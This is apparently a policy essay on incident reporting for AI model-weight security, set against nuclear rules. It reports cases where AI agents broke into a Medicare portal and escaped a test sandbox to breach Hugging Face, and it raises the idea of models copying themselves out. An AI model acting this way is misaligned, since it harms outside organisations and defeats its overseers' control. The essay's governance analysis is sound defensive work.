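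Using a restricted model without permission is another kind of intrusion. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at an Anthropic contractor used his existing access and guessed the model's online location. The group knew Anthropic's naming patterns from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

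Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* recounts Bloomberg's report that the group had used Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it, about two weeks before the press found out. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign of any effect on its internal systems.

At a nuclear site, this would resemble an outsider getting in with an insider's help, which the licensee must report within four hours. The most useful early report might have come from Mercor, because Anthropic could have moved the model somewhere harder to guess if it had been warned that its naming patterns had leaked. Without that warning, Anthropic could still cut off the group's access once it knew who they were, but it couldn't have shut them out if they had copied the weights.

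### OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the New York Times, whose article The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

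OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They didn't tell the FBI either (Digital Trends, *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*). Bedigan (2024) reported in the Independent that the company did not see the incident as a threat to national security. Executives believed the hacker was an individual with no ties to a foreign government, according to Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023*.

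A company can reasonably decide not to notify customers if no customer data was stolen, but that has little bearing on whether the FBI should know that someone is collecting design details from a leading AI company.

The belief about who the hacker was is more relevant, but a company can't easily check it alone, whereas the FBI may have seen the same methods used against someone else. The NRC dropped the word "credible" from its rule on threats for much the same reason.

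The most similar event at a nuclear plant is malware copying files from the office network, which the licensee must report within eight hours. OpenAI couldn't have recovered the design details by reporting the intrusion early, but the FBI could have checked whether the executives' belief was correct, and other developers could have looked for the same intruder.

### Two insiders

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, secretly uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the indictment described in HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. The trade secrets covered the chips, networking hardware and software of Google's AI supercomputers, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). In January 2026 a jury convicted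 him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

Google noticed in December 2023, when Ding transferred more files while he was in China. He told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reports that he resigned on 26 December, and that three days later Google learned he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Google seems to have called the FBI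 only after that.

The NRC would have wanted the call earlier, while Google was still checking Ding's explanation. The closest comparison is with the theft of classified technology from an enrichment plant. But he had finished the uploads in the indictment seven months before Google noticed anything, so a faster call in December would have protected little of what he had taken. Its main value would have been to reduce the risk that he left the country before the FBI could act. (He was still in California when the FBI arrested him in March.)

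Google would have gained more by noticing sooner. Between October 2022 and March 2023, a colleague regularly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to hide that he was in China. At a nuclear site, a badge in use while its owner is abroad would at least belong in the log. Anyone who compared the badge records with Ding's travel might have started asking questions a year earlier.

At the trial, Ding's lawyer argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of employees had access to them. The jury convicted him anyway, but a developer that tells the government its controls have failed may be giving a future defendant evidence for a similar argument, unless the law keeps such reports out of court.

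The second insider case is still an allegation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that someone had hidden it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data.

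OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI, which knew of it by 8 October. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that prosecutors asked the court that day to seal the case because the engineer might flee. He had a ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors have not alleged a motive or accused a foreign government of directing him. A court later ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

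Keeping the discovery quiet appears to have helped. OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it recorded the engineer coming in and checking behind the television, according to the criminal complaint reported in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). If OpenAI had announced its find on 30 September, whoever planted the recorder would presumably have stayed away. Reporting early to an authority doesn't rule out telling the public later.

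The engineer allegedly had no authority to enter the room, so at a nuclear site this would count as access by an unauthorised person and would have to be reported within four hours.

There may have been earlier signs too. The complaint alleges that the engineer used a workplace tool to look up where executives met, and that cameras filmed him near the room almost a dozen times in September. These actions resemble suspicious activity under the nuclear rule. Reporting them might have led to a search before anyone planted the recorder, although most employees look up meeting rooms to attend meetings.

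### The Medicare portal

At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal. (Many reports give the American date, 18 June.) The agent had been researching medical spending and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

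OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of its agents' test and training runs, and had documented it internally by 12 August. It didn't write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company has since said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

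The NRC counts its reporting deadlines from discovery to avoid this kind of delay, which left the Australian portal exposed. Services Australia took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, 88 days after the break-in and at least 34 days after OpenAI knew about the break-in. Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it during that time. A two-line warning in August would have been enough for Services Australia to close the portal, and OpenAI could have sent the details later.

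OpenAI also sent the news by a slow route, emailing a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the message. A telephone call, like those the NRC requires, would have been quicker.

The government was responsible for some of the later delay. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The agency's head of information security wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. In New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long", Asianet Newsable's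 *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reported.

For Services Australia, the incident was an actual entry by an intruder, which a nuclear site would have to report within four hours of discovering it. OpenAI's role has no close nuclear equivalent, because the NRC's rules cover attacks on a licensee's own site, not a licensee's equipment breaking into someone else's. The nearest equivalent is a failed control with no substitute in place, which must be reported within eight hours.

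### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out through flaws in Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software, and searched Hugging Face for material related to their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, ran commands on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

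Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and said it had already told law enforcement, although it didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A nuclear licensee would also have had to report the intrusion by phone without knowing who the intruder was.

The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that it had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

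Neither company had been able to make the connection alone, but they made it within a day of comparing their information. Of all these cases, this one best supports the NRC's argument that someone should receive reports from every site.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it wasn't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. On-call staff found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test didn't have to stop.
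- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took the server offline that day and told its manufacturer about the flaw the day after.

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet.

At a nuclear site, the June scanning would be like an intruder probing the fence. The July discovery would be like finding that someone had tampered with a security system, which a reactor operator must report no matter how quickly it repairs the damage. A call on 5 July would have let someone outside OpenAI ask whether it was safe to resume the tests two days later.

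The call might still have left out the most important fact. According to OpenAI, on-call staff had seen the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand what it meant. As at Peach Bottom, people lower in the organization knew something that those who would make the report did not. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

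The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They set up connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research network to the internet. This exposure resembles an unguarded hole in a nuclear site's fence, which must be reported within eight hours, more than it resembles a theft. For anyone worried about stolen weights, it may be the more troubling part of the incident, because human thieves could look for the same kind of opening.

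### Where the time went

The next table splits the delays into the time before discovery and the time after. In the Hugging Face row, the discovery date is the day OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

| Case | From the start to discovery | From discovery to telling an authority | From discovery to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's staff forum | At most about 4 months | No report, as of July 2024 | About 15 months |
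| Google's AI secrets | About 18 months | At most about 3 months | About 3 months |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Hugging Face had already reported it | 1 day |
| Recorder at OpenAI | About 2 days | At most 8 days | 13 days |

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have made the most difference in the forum and Medicare cases, where OpenAI knew and waited. It would have made little difference in the theft at Google, where most of the delay came before anyone noticed.

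Five cases are too few for an average delay to mean much, and they are not a random sample. Journalists uncovered the forum intrusion, prosecutors made the two insider cases public, and the victims or OpenAI revealed the other two. The sample would not include an intrusion that a developer stopped early and that interested no journalist or prosecutor.

OpenAI appears in four of the five cases, but this doesn't show that its security is worse than its competitors'. It found the Medicare break-in because it searched old records after the Hugging Face attack, and a company that never searched would have fewer known cases. Anthropic has also found cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems during tests. It disclosed three in July, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026), and a fourth in September,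 according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

Much of the evidence also comes from the companies involved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack only from 7 to 13 July, so their review didn't cover the warnings in May, June and early July.

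The sample also omits intrusions that are still undiscovered or undisclosed, so it probably understates the delays. A similar table compiled from public information in the summer of 2023 would have omitted both the Ding and OpenAI cases, even though Ding had finished the uploads described in the indictment and OpenAI's staff knew about the forum intrusion. A theft of weights could likewise be missing from the table today.

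## Writing a reporting duty for attempted theft of model weights

OpenAI decided for itself whether to report the intruder in its staff forum. A legal duty would have to specify in advance which intrusions must be reported. The nuclear rule has most of the parts such a duty needs, though several of them are a poor fit for model weights. The draft below is original, and no agency, legislature or company has proposed it. It goes through the nuclear rule part by part and suggests a possible equivalent for each at an AI developer.

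Some of the ideas for this duty come from published proposals. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) draws partly on the NRC. Under its proposal, developers would write a case that a model they release doesn't threaten national security, and would have 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in that case, including near misses. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, sketches several options. The strictest, SAFE-AI, would require developers to submit security plans to a government body, report serious incidents within 72 hours and summarise intrusion attempts every quarter. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim) also covers events that could have caused harm but didn't.

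*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, but no binding duty to report a near miss.

### Where the fence would go

The nuclear rule on attempted entry works because everyone at the site knows where the protected area begins. A developer would have to define similar boundaries on its network.

The *weight zone*, the counterpart of a vital area, would contain every machine that can read a covered model's complete weights. These are the servers that train and run the model and the storage that holds saved copies. The *access zone*, the counterpart of the protected area, would contain the systems that control access to the weight zone, such as those that manage permissions or install software on its servers. Ordinary office systems would fall outside both.

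The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for AI developers, already sets a similar boundary. Its chapter on *security architecture* places "Weight Enclaves" inside a wider secure network, with stricter controls on the systems with direct access to weights. Some developers would have trouble setting such a boundary today, because researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Under the draft, a laptop holding the weights would belong to the weight zone, which gives the developer a good reason to remove them.

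The duty would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, unless the developer has published the weights. It would include unreleased models and partly trained copies that a thief could finish training.

### What "degraded" would mean

At a nuclear site, a security measure has degraded if it no longer does what the approved plan requires. AI developers have no approved plans. In the policies covered by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies commit to protecting weights against increasingly capable thieves, but each company wrote its own policy.

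*Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024, is the usual starting point for a common baseline. It sets out five security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. According to Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

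Most of the later work concerns level 5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The SL5 standard appeared in March 2026 with 43 controls. It concentrates on the buildings, hardware and staff that developers must start planning now to have ready by 2028 or 2029.

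Level 5 would be a poor baseline for a reporting duty. If developers can't reach it before 2028, their security would count as "degraded" even under normal conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A reporting duty needs a baseline that the developer normally meets, so that falling below it shows that security has weakened. Level 3 is more realistic, and Mitch and colleagues suggest roughly that level for the controls that would be compulsory for everyone, with stronger protection for the most powerful models.

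No wording in a reporting rule can supply the missing baseline by itself. Somebody has to require a plan, and somebody outside the company has to read it. The draft would require each plan to state at least:

- which machines belong to each zone;
- who can read the weights, and whose approval they need;
- how the developer records each reading and each transfer;
- how much data can leave the weight zone per second;
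- how quickly a substitute must take over from each failed control.

Ortega's scheme could be used until an agency can approve such plans. The developer would file its own claims, such as "no single employee can copy the weights", and report anything that shows a claim to be false. Ortega concedes that this encourages companies to claim as little as possible, so he suggests that the agency check for certain broad claims. The list above would serve the same purpose, because a developer would have to address every subject on it, even though it could choose its own figures.

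### How long a gap can stay open

When an alarm fails at a nuclear site, the site posts a guard in its place. If the system that records who reads the weights fails, a developer could block all reading until it is back, require a second person to approve each request, or switch to a backup recorder. Software can put any of these measures in place in seconds, so a developer has less excuse than a nuclear site for going without a substitute safeguard.

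The time allowed for putting a substitute safeguard in place can be based on how long a theft would take. If the weights occupy S bytes and the connection out of the zone carries at most R bits per second, copying them takes at least 8S/R seconds. For a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, that is about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 200 megabits per second, copying takes about 11 hours, or just under three if the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size. With that limit, a plan that allows one hour for the substitute would leave a reasonable margin.

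This works only if the traffic limit doesn't depend on the control that failed. It also doesn't cover someone carrying the weights out on a disk. But it gives the agency a reason to question a plan that allows a day, and the developer a reason to slow the connection. Mitch and colleagues recommend more testing of such limits, and note that existing security standards don't cover them.

As at a nuclear site, the developer would also have to check whether anyone had used the gap before the substitute took over. The draft goes further than the NRC by letting a failure stay in the log only if the substitute started in time *and* other records cover the minutes in between. If those records were missing, the developer would have to call, so it couldn't avoid a report by keeping poor records.

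### A theft that leaves everything in place

When someone steals plutonium, an inventory eventually comes up short. Copied weights are still on the server, so counting them tells the developer nothing.

The nearest substitute is for the developer to compare the total traffic out of the weight zone each week with the transfers and responses to customers that it can account for. It would have to treat an unexplained difference above a set size as possible theft, but could ignore smaller ones, as in nuclear accounting. This would expose a thief who copied the whole file in one night, but a patient thief could stay below the limit by copying a little each day.

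Late discovery is also a problem. Google took about 18 months to notice Linwei Ding's theft. The draft would require developers to keep access and traffic records for two years, so that staff who find one suspicious transfer can look for earlier ones.

The duty would also require the caller to say what the stolen model can do. The NRC already knows how plutonium can be used, but an agency told about a stolen AI model may not know whether it is good at hacking hospital computer systems. Eighteen months after a theft, nobody can get the copy back, and warning likely victims may be the most useful thing left to do. Requiring this information can therefore make a late report more useful, though it wouldn't make the theft easier to notice.

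The *time of discovery* needs a stricter definition than the NRC's, because on-call staff may notice a problem before their managers understand it, as they did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. In the draft, the time limit for reporting would start when anyone on the rota for security or infrastructure alerts sees the problem or hears about it. An alert that nobody opens for 24 hours would also count as discovered.

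### Probing that never stops

If every automated login attempt required a call, the few important calls would be hard to pick out. The Frontier Model Forum makes this objection to broad reporting duties in general in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing.

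The objection is right about failed passwords, so the draft would require a call only if the intruder entered one of the two zones, or tried to with something that might have worked: a genuine credential, a flaw the developer hadn't fixed, or help from an insider. All other attempts would go into a quarterly count, as Mitch and colleagues propose. NRC staff reached a similar position on attacks against nuclear plants' computers, and it accounts fairly well for the difference between attempts on a fence and attempts on a firewall.

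The draft also doesn't require staff to judge whether an event could plausibly lead to disaster. Ortega criticises a definition of that kind from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, because the people on call may have no way to judge this. They can usually tell whose password someone used and which machine he reached.

The agency should be able to handle the calls, because so few companies train models of this size. If fifteen developers each called once a week, which seems like a lot, the agency would receive about two calls a day.

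Voluntary sharing is harder to justify when an intruder reaches the weights. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information on threats such as unauthorised access to models, and the Forum says this has led to security improvements. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how the agreement works unclear. A company can also choose not to report the attempts that would embarrass it most. Before 2023, the NRC relied on voluntary reports of suspicious activity and found them inconsistent.

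The Forum fears that companies will share less information if sharing it can set off a legal duty. The draft could address this by adding one sentence to establish that a warning from another company doesn't start the deadline, but whatever the developer then finds on its own systems does.

### Who would answer the telephone

AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC's operations centre to report to. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single lead agency because companies complained of having too many government contacts. They name the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as one candidate, but say that CISA or the National Security Agency may be better suited to work that depends on intelligence.

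The draft gives the job to CISA, mainly because CISA will have to receive cyber incident reports from many industries anyway. CISA would run a weight-security desk day and night. The desk would tell the FBI about suspected crimes and warn other developers, without naming the developer that called.

The Forum points out that the ability to receive reports is different from the ability to act on them. Congress could easily pass the reporting duty without providing for a desk to handle the reports. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is about five people's work once holidays are counted, and the desk would need engineers who understand how developers store weights. There is little point in asking a security team to call in the middle of the night unless this small staff is already in place, so the draft would postpone the reporting duty until CISA certified that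 the desk was open.

Weights are also stored on computers that belong to cloud companies. Under the nuclear rule, the centre that tracks a shipment can make the reporting call for the licensee. Similarly, the draft would require a cloud provider that hosts covered weights to report what it sees on its own systems, and one call could count for both companies. The developer would have to tell the provider which machines hold the weights, since a provider can see a large file leaving without knowing what is in it. This duty would cover providers within reach of American law. For weights in a foreign data centre, the developer would need to put the same duty in the contract and might have trouble enforcing it.

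A central file of these reports would be worth stealing, just as a file on the weak points of nuclear plants would be. Under the draft, developers would keep the full plans on their own premises, where inspectors could read them. The first call would leave out the names and locations of machines. The quarterly summary would cover only gaps the developer had already closed, and would give only the type of control, the cause and how long each gap lasted.

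The file would still carry some risk, because even without locations it would show which developer makes the most mistakes. But a state that has one developer's credentials may already be trying them on the others, who can't look for this if nobody tells them. That warning seems worth the risk for attempted thefts. The benefit less clearly outweighs the risk for minor faults, which is why those details reach the desk late and in outline.

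### The draft duty

Every deadline in the table runs from discovery.

| Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Reported or recorded | Not reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to believe that a person or an AI system has copied covered weights without permission, tried to, or threatened to | 4 hours, by telephone | The desk, which alerts the FBI | A filter stops weight files on their way to an unknown server | An engineer copies weights to the wrong approved server by mistake; the developer only logs it |
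| Unauthorised entry to the weight or access zone, or an attempt that used a genuine credential, an unfixed flaw or an insider | 24 hours, by telephone | The desk | A stranger uses a stolen password to log in to the permissions system | A program guesses passwords at the public login page and fails |
| A failed control with no timely substitute or no records of the gap, or a new flaw that could defeat the whole plan | 24 hours, by telephone | The desk | The record of who reads the weights is off for three weeks | The recorder stops and the storage refuses all requests until it restarts; the developer only logs it |
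| Suspicious activity aimed at the weights or the people who guard them | 24 hours, by telephone | The FBI, then the desk | A stranger offers an engineer money to explain where the weights are | A journalist asks the press office about security |
| Failures covered in time, and honest mistakes with weights | 24 hours, in writing | The developer's log, with a summary to the desk each quarter | A backup recorder takes over within a minute | A planned test that staff approved and supervised |

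The first row mentions AI systems because a model, unlike plutonium, might try to copy itself out. The SL5 standard's *threat model* treats this as a form of insider threat. The people on call shouldn't have to work out whether a thief or a model is responsible before they report an attempt.

The draft doesn't require a call within 15 minutes. An armed attack is usually obvious when it happens, but staff investigating a network intrusion may need an hour just to learn which accounts the intruder controls. A four-hour deadline still leaves time to warn other developers the same night. The remaining calls share a 24-hour deadline, so that staff don't waste time deciding which of several short deadlines applies.

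The Forum also warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the company must have finished its analysis by then. In the call, the draft would require the developer to say only what happened, whether it is over, which model is involved and what the caller doesn't know yet. The developer would explain the cause in a written report within 60 days, and could correct or withdraw the call before then.

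The duty doesn't cover design secrets, because a duty to report every leaked idea would be nearly impossible to obey. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that, unlike weights, design secrets can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so a developer can't draw a zone around them. Under this draft, the intrusion into OpenAI's forum would require a call only if the posts revealed how the company protected its weights, or if the hacker seemed to be looking for that information. Some readers will think this leaves too much out.

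### A stolen credential at 01:10

In this invented example, a developer stores the trillion-weight model described earlier, limits outgoing traffic to 200 megabits per second and allows one hour to cover a failed recorder.

At 01:10 on a Tuesday, someone logs in to the access zone with an engineer's credential, and nobody notices. At 01:52 a filter blocks the transfer of 40 gigabytes of files to a rented server outside the company. The engineer on call opens the alert at 02:05 and recognises the files as part of the weights.

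The deadline starts at 02:05, although the intruder got in almost an hour earlier. The engineer first checks for an innocent explanation and rings the credential's owner, who was asleep and hasn't logged in since Monday afternoon. At 02:20 the engineer cancels the credential.

He and the security lead now have to choose a row in the table. If the only problem were the stolen credential, they would have 24 hours to report. But somebody also tried to send weights to an unknown server, which gives them reason to believe that a theft was attempted, so they have until 06:05. The deadline is the same even though the filter stopped the transfer and they don't know who tried it.

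The lead calls the desk at 03:15. She reports an attempted theft with a stolen credential, says the company blocked the transfer, and gives the address of the rented server. She adds that the company has found no sign of an earlier transfer but hasn't finished looking. At 03:40 the desk sends the address to the other developers. One of them finds the address in its records from Sunday, among thousands of failed logins it had no reason to single out.

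At 06:40 the investigators check the records of who has read the weights and find none after 23:30 on Sunday. The recorder has been off for more than 31 hours, long enough for a thief to copy the whole model at the permitted speed with 20 hours to spare. The investigators block all access to the weights at 06:45.

The missing recorder is reportable by itself because nobody covered it within the hour, and for that alone the developer would have until 06:40 on Wednesday. But it also undermines what the lead told the desk at 03:15. The draft gives significant new facts the same deadline as the original event, so she has until 10:40 on Tuesday. She calls at 07:20 and says the company can no longer rule out a successful theft.

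By Thursday afternoon there is better news from the cloud provider, whose own totals of outgoing traffic show that only 6 gigabytes left the weight zone while the recorder was off. Even a compressed copy of the model would take up about 250 gigabytes. The investigators also search the rest of the company's network, in case the intruder had moved a copy there to collect later, and find nothing. Finally, a technician remembers that he turned the recorder off on Sunday for a storage upgrade and forgot to turn it back on, so the gap in recording had nothing to do with the intruder.

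At 15:00 the lead calls again. She corrects the report to say that nobody took a complete copy, and explains why the recorder was off. She doesn't withdraw anything, because someone did try to steal the weights and the recorder did fail.

The draft follows the nuclear cyber rule in requiring a log entry even for events that the developer has telephoned in. Staff opened this one on Tuesday and completed it on Thursday:

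- Event: recorder for weight storage off from Sunday 23:30, discovered Tuesday 06:40.
- Substitute: none until Tuesday 06:45, when staff blocked all access. The plan allows one hour.
- Cause: a technician turned it off for an upgrade. The procedure has no step for turning it back on.
- Possible theft: no complete copy left, according to the provider's traffic totals.
- Earlier events: the same mistake in March. The response then was a reminder by e-mail.
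- Correction: storage will refuse all requests whenever the recorder is off. Due in two weeks.

The name of the storage system and the details of the filter go in a restricted file. The line about March may be the most useful, because it shows the company had already tried the easy fix.

### Giving developers a reason to look

A company that must report what it finds may investigate less thoroughly. In the example, the investigators could have stopped at 06:00, satisfied that the filter had worked. Instead they read the access records, which made the incident more embarrassing for the company. Its lawyers might have preferred that they hadn't, because a report might later help customers to sue, or help a thief's defence, as Ding's trial suggested.

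The penalties that Mitch and colleagues give as examples would make this worse. The penalty for a late report would be between $100,000 and $500,000, while fines for systemic security failures would begin at $10 million. A developer that discovered such a failure could save a lot of money by saying nothing, unless it expected someone else to find out. The draft would reverse this incentive. A prompt report could not by itself lead to a fine or serve as evidence in a lawsuit, although the underlying facts still could. The penalty for deliberately hiding an event would be higher than the penalty for the worst failure it concealed.

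There are examples outside nuclear security of protecting companies that report. The survey of twenty jurisdictions describes Indian guidelines under which companies can report to a national AI incident database without threat of penalty. Mitch and colleagues also want Congress to make clear that existing legal protections for sharing information about cyber threats cover AI developers.

Protection from penalties doesn't help if a company isn't looking for attempted thefts. Mitch and colleagues give the example of the US Department of Defense, which used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample of contractors in 2019, they found some without multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

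For weights, inspectors could run a more direct test. After telling only one or two people at the developer, they would put a harmless file about the size of the weights in the weight zone and try to send it out. They would then see whether anyone noticed, how long it took, and whether the company called the desk. A company that missed the file would have to explain why, and the agency would know that a year without calls from that company was weak evidence that no one had tried to steal its weights.
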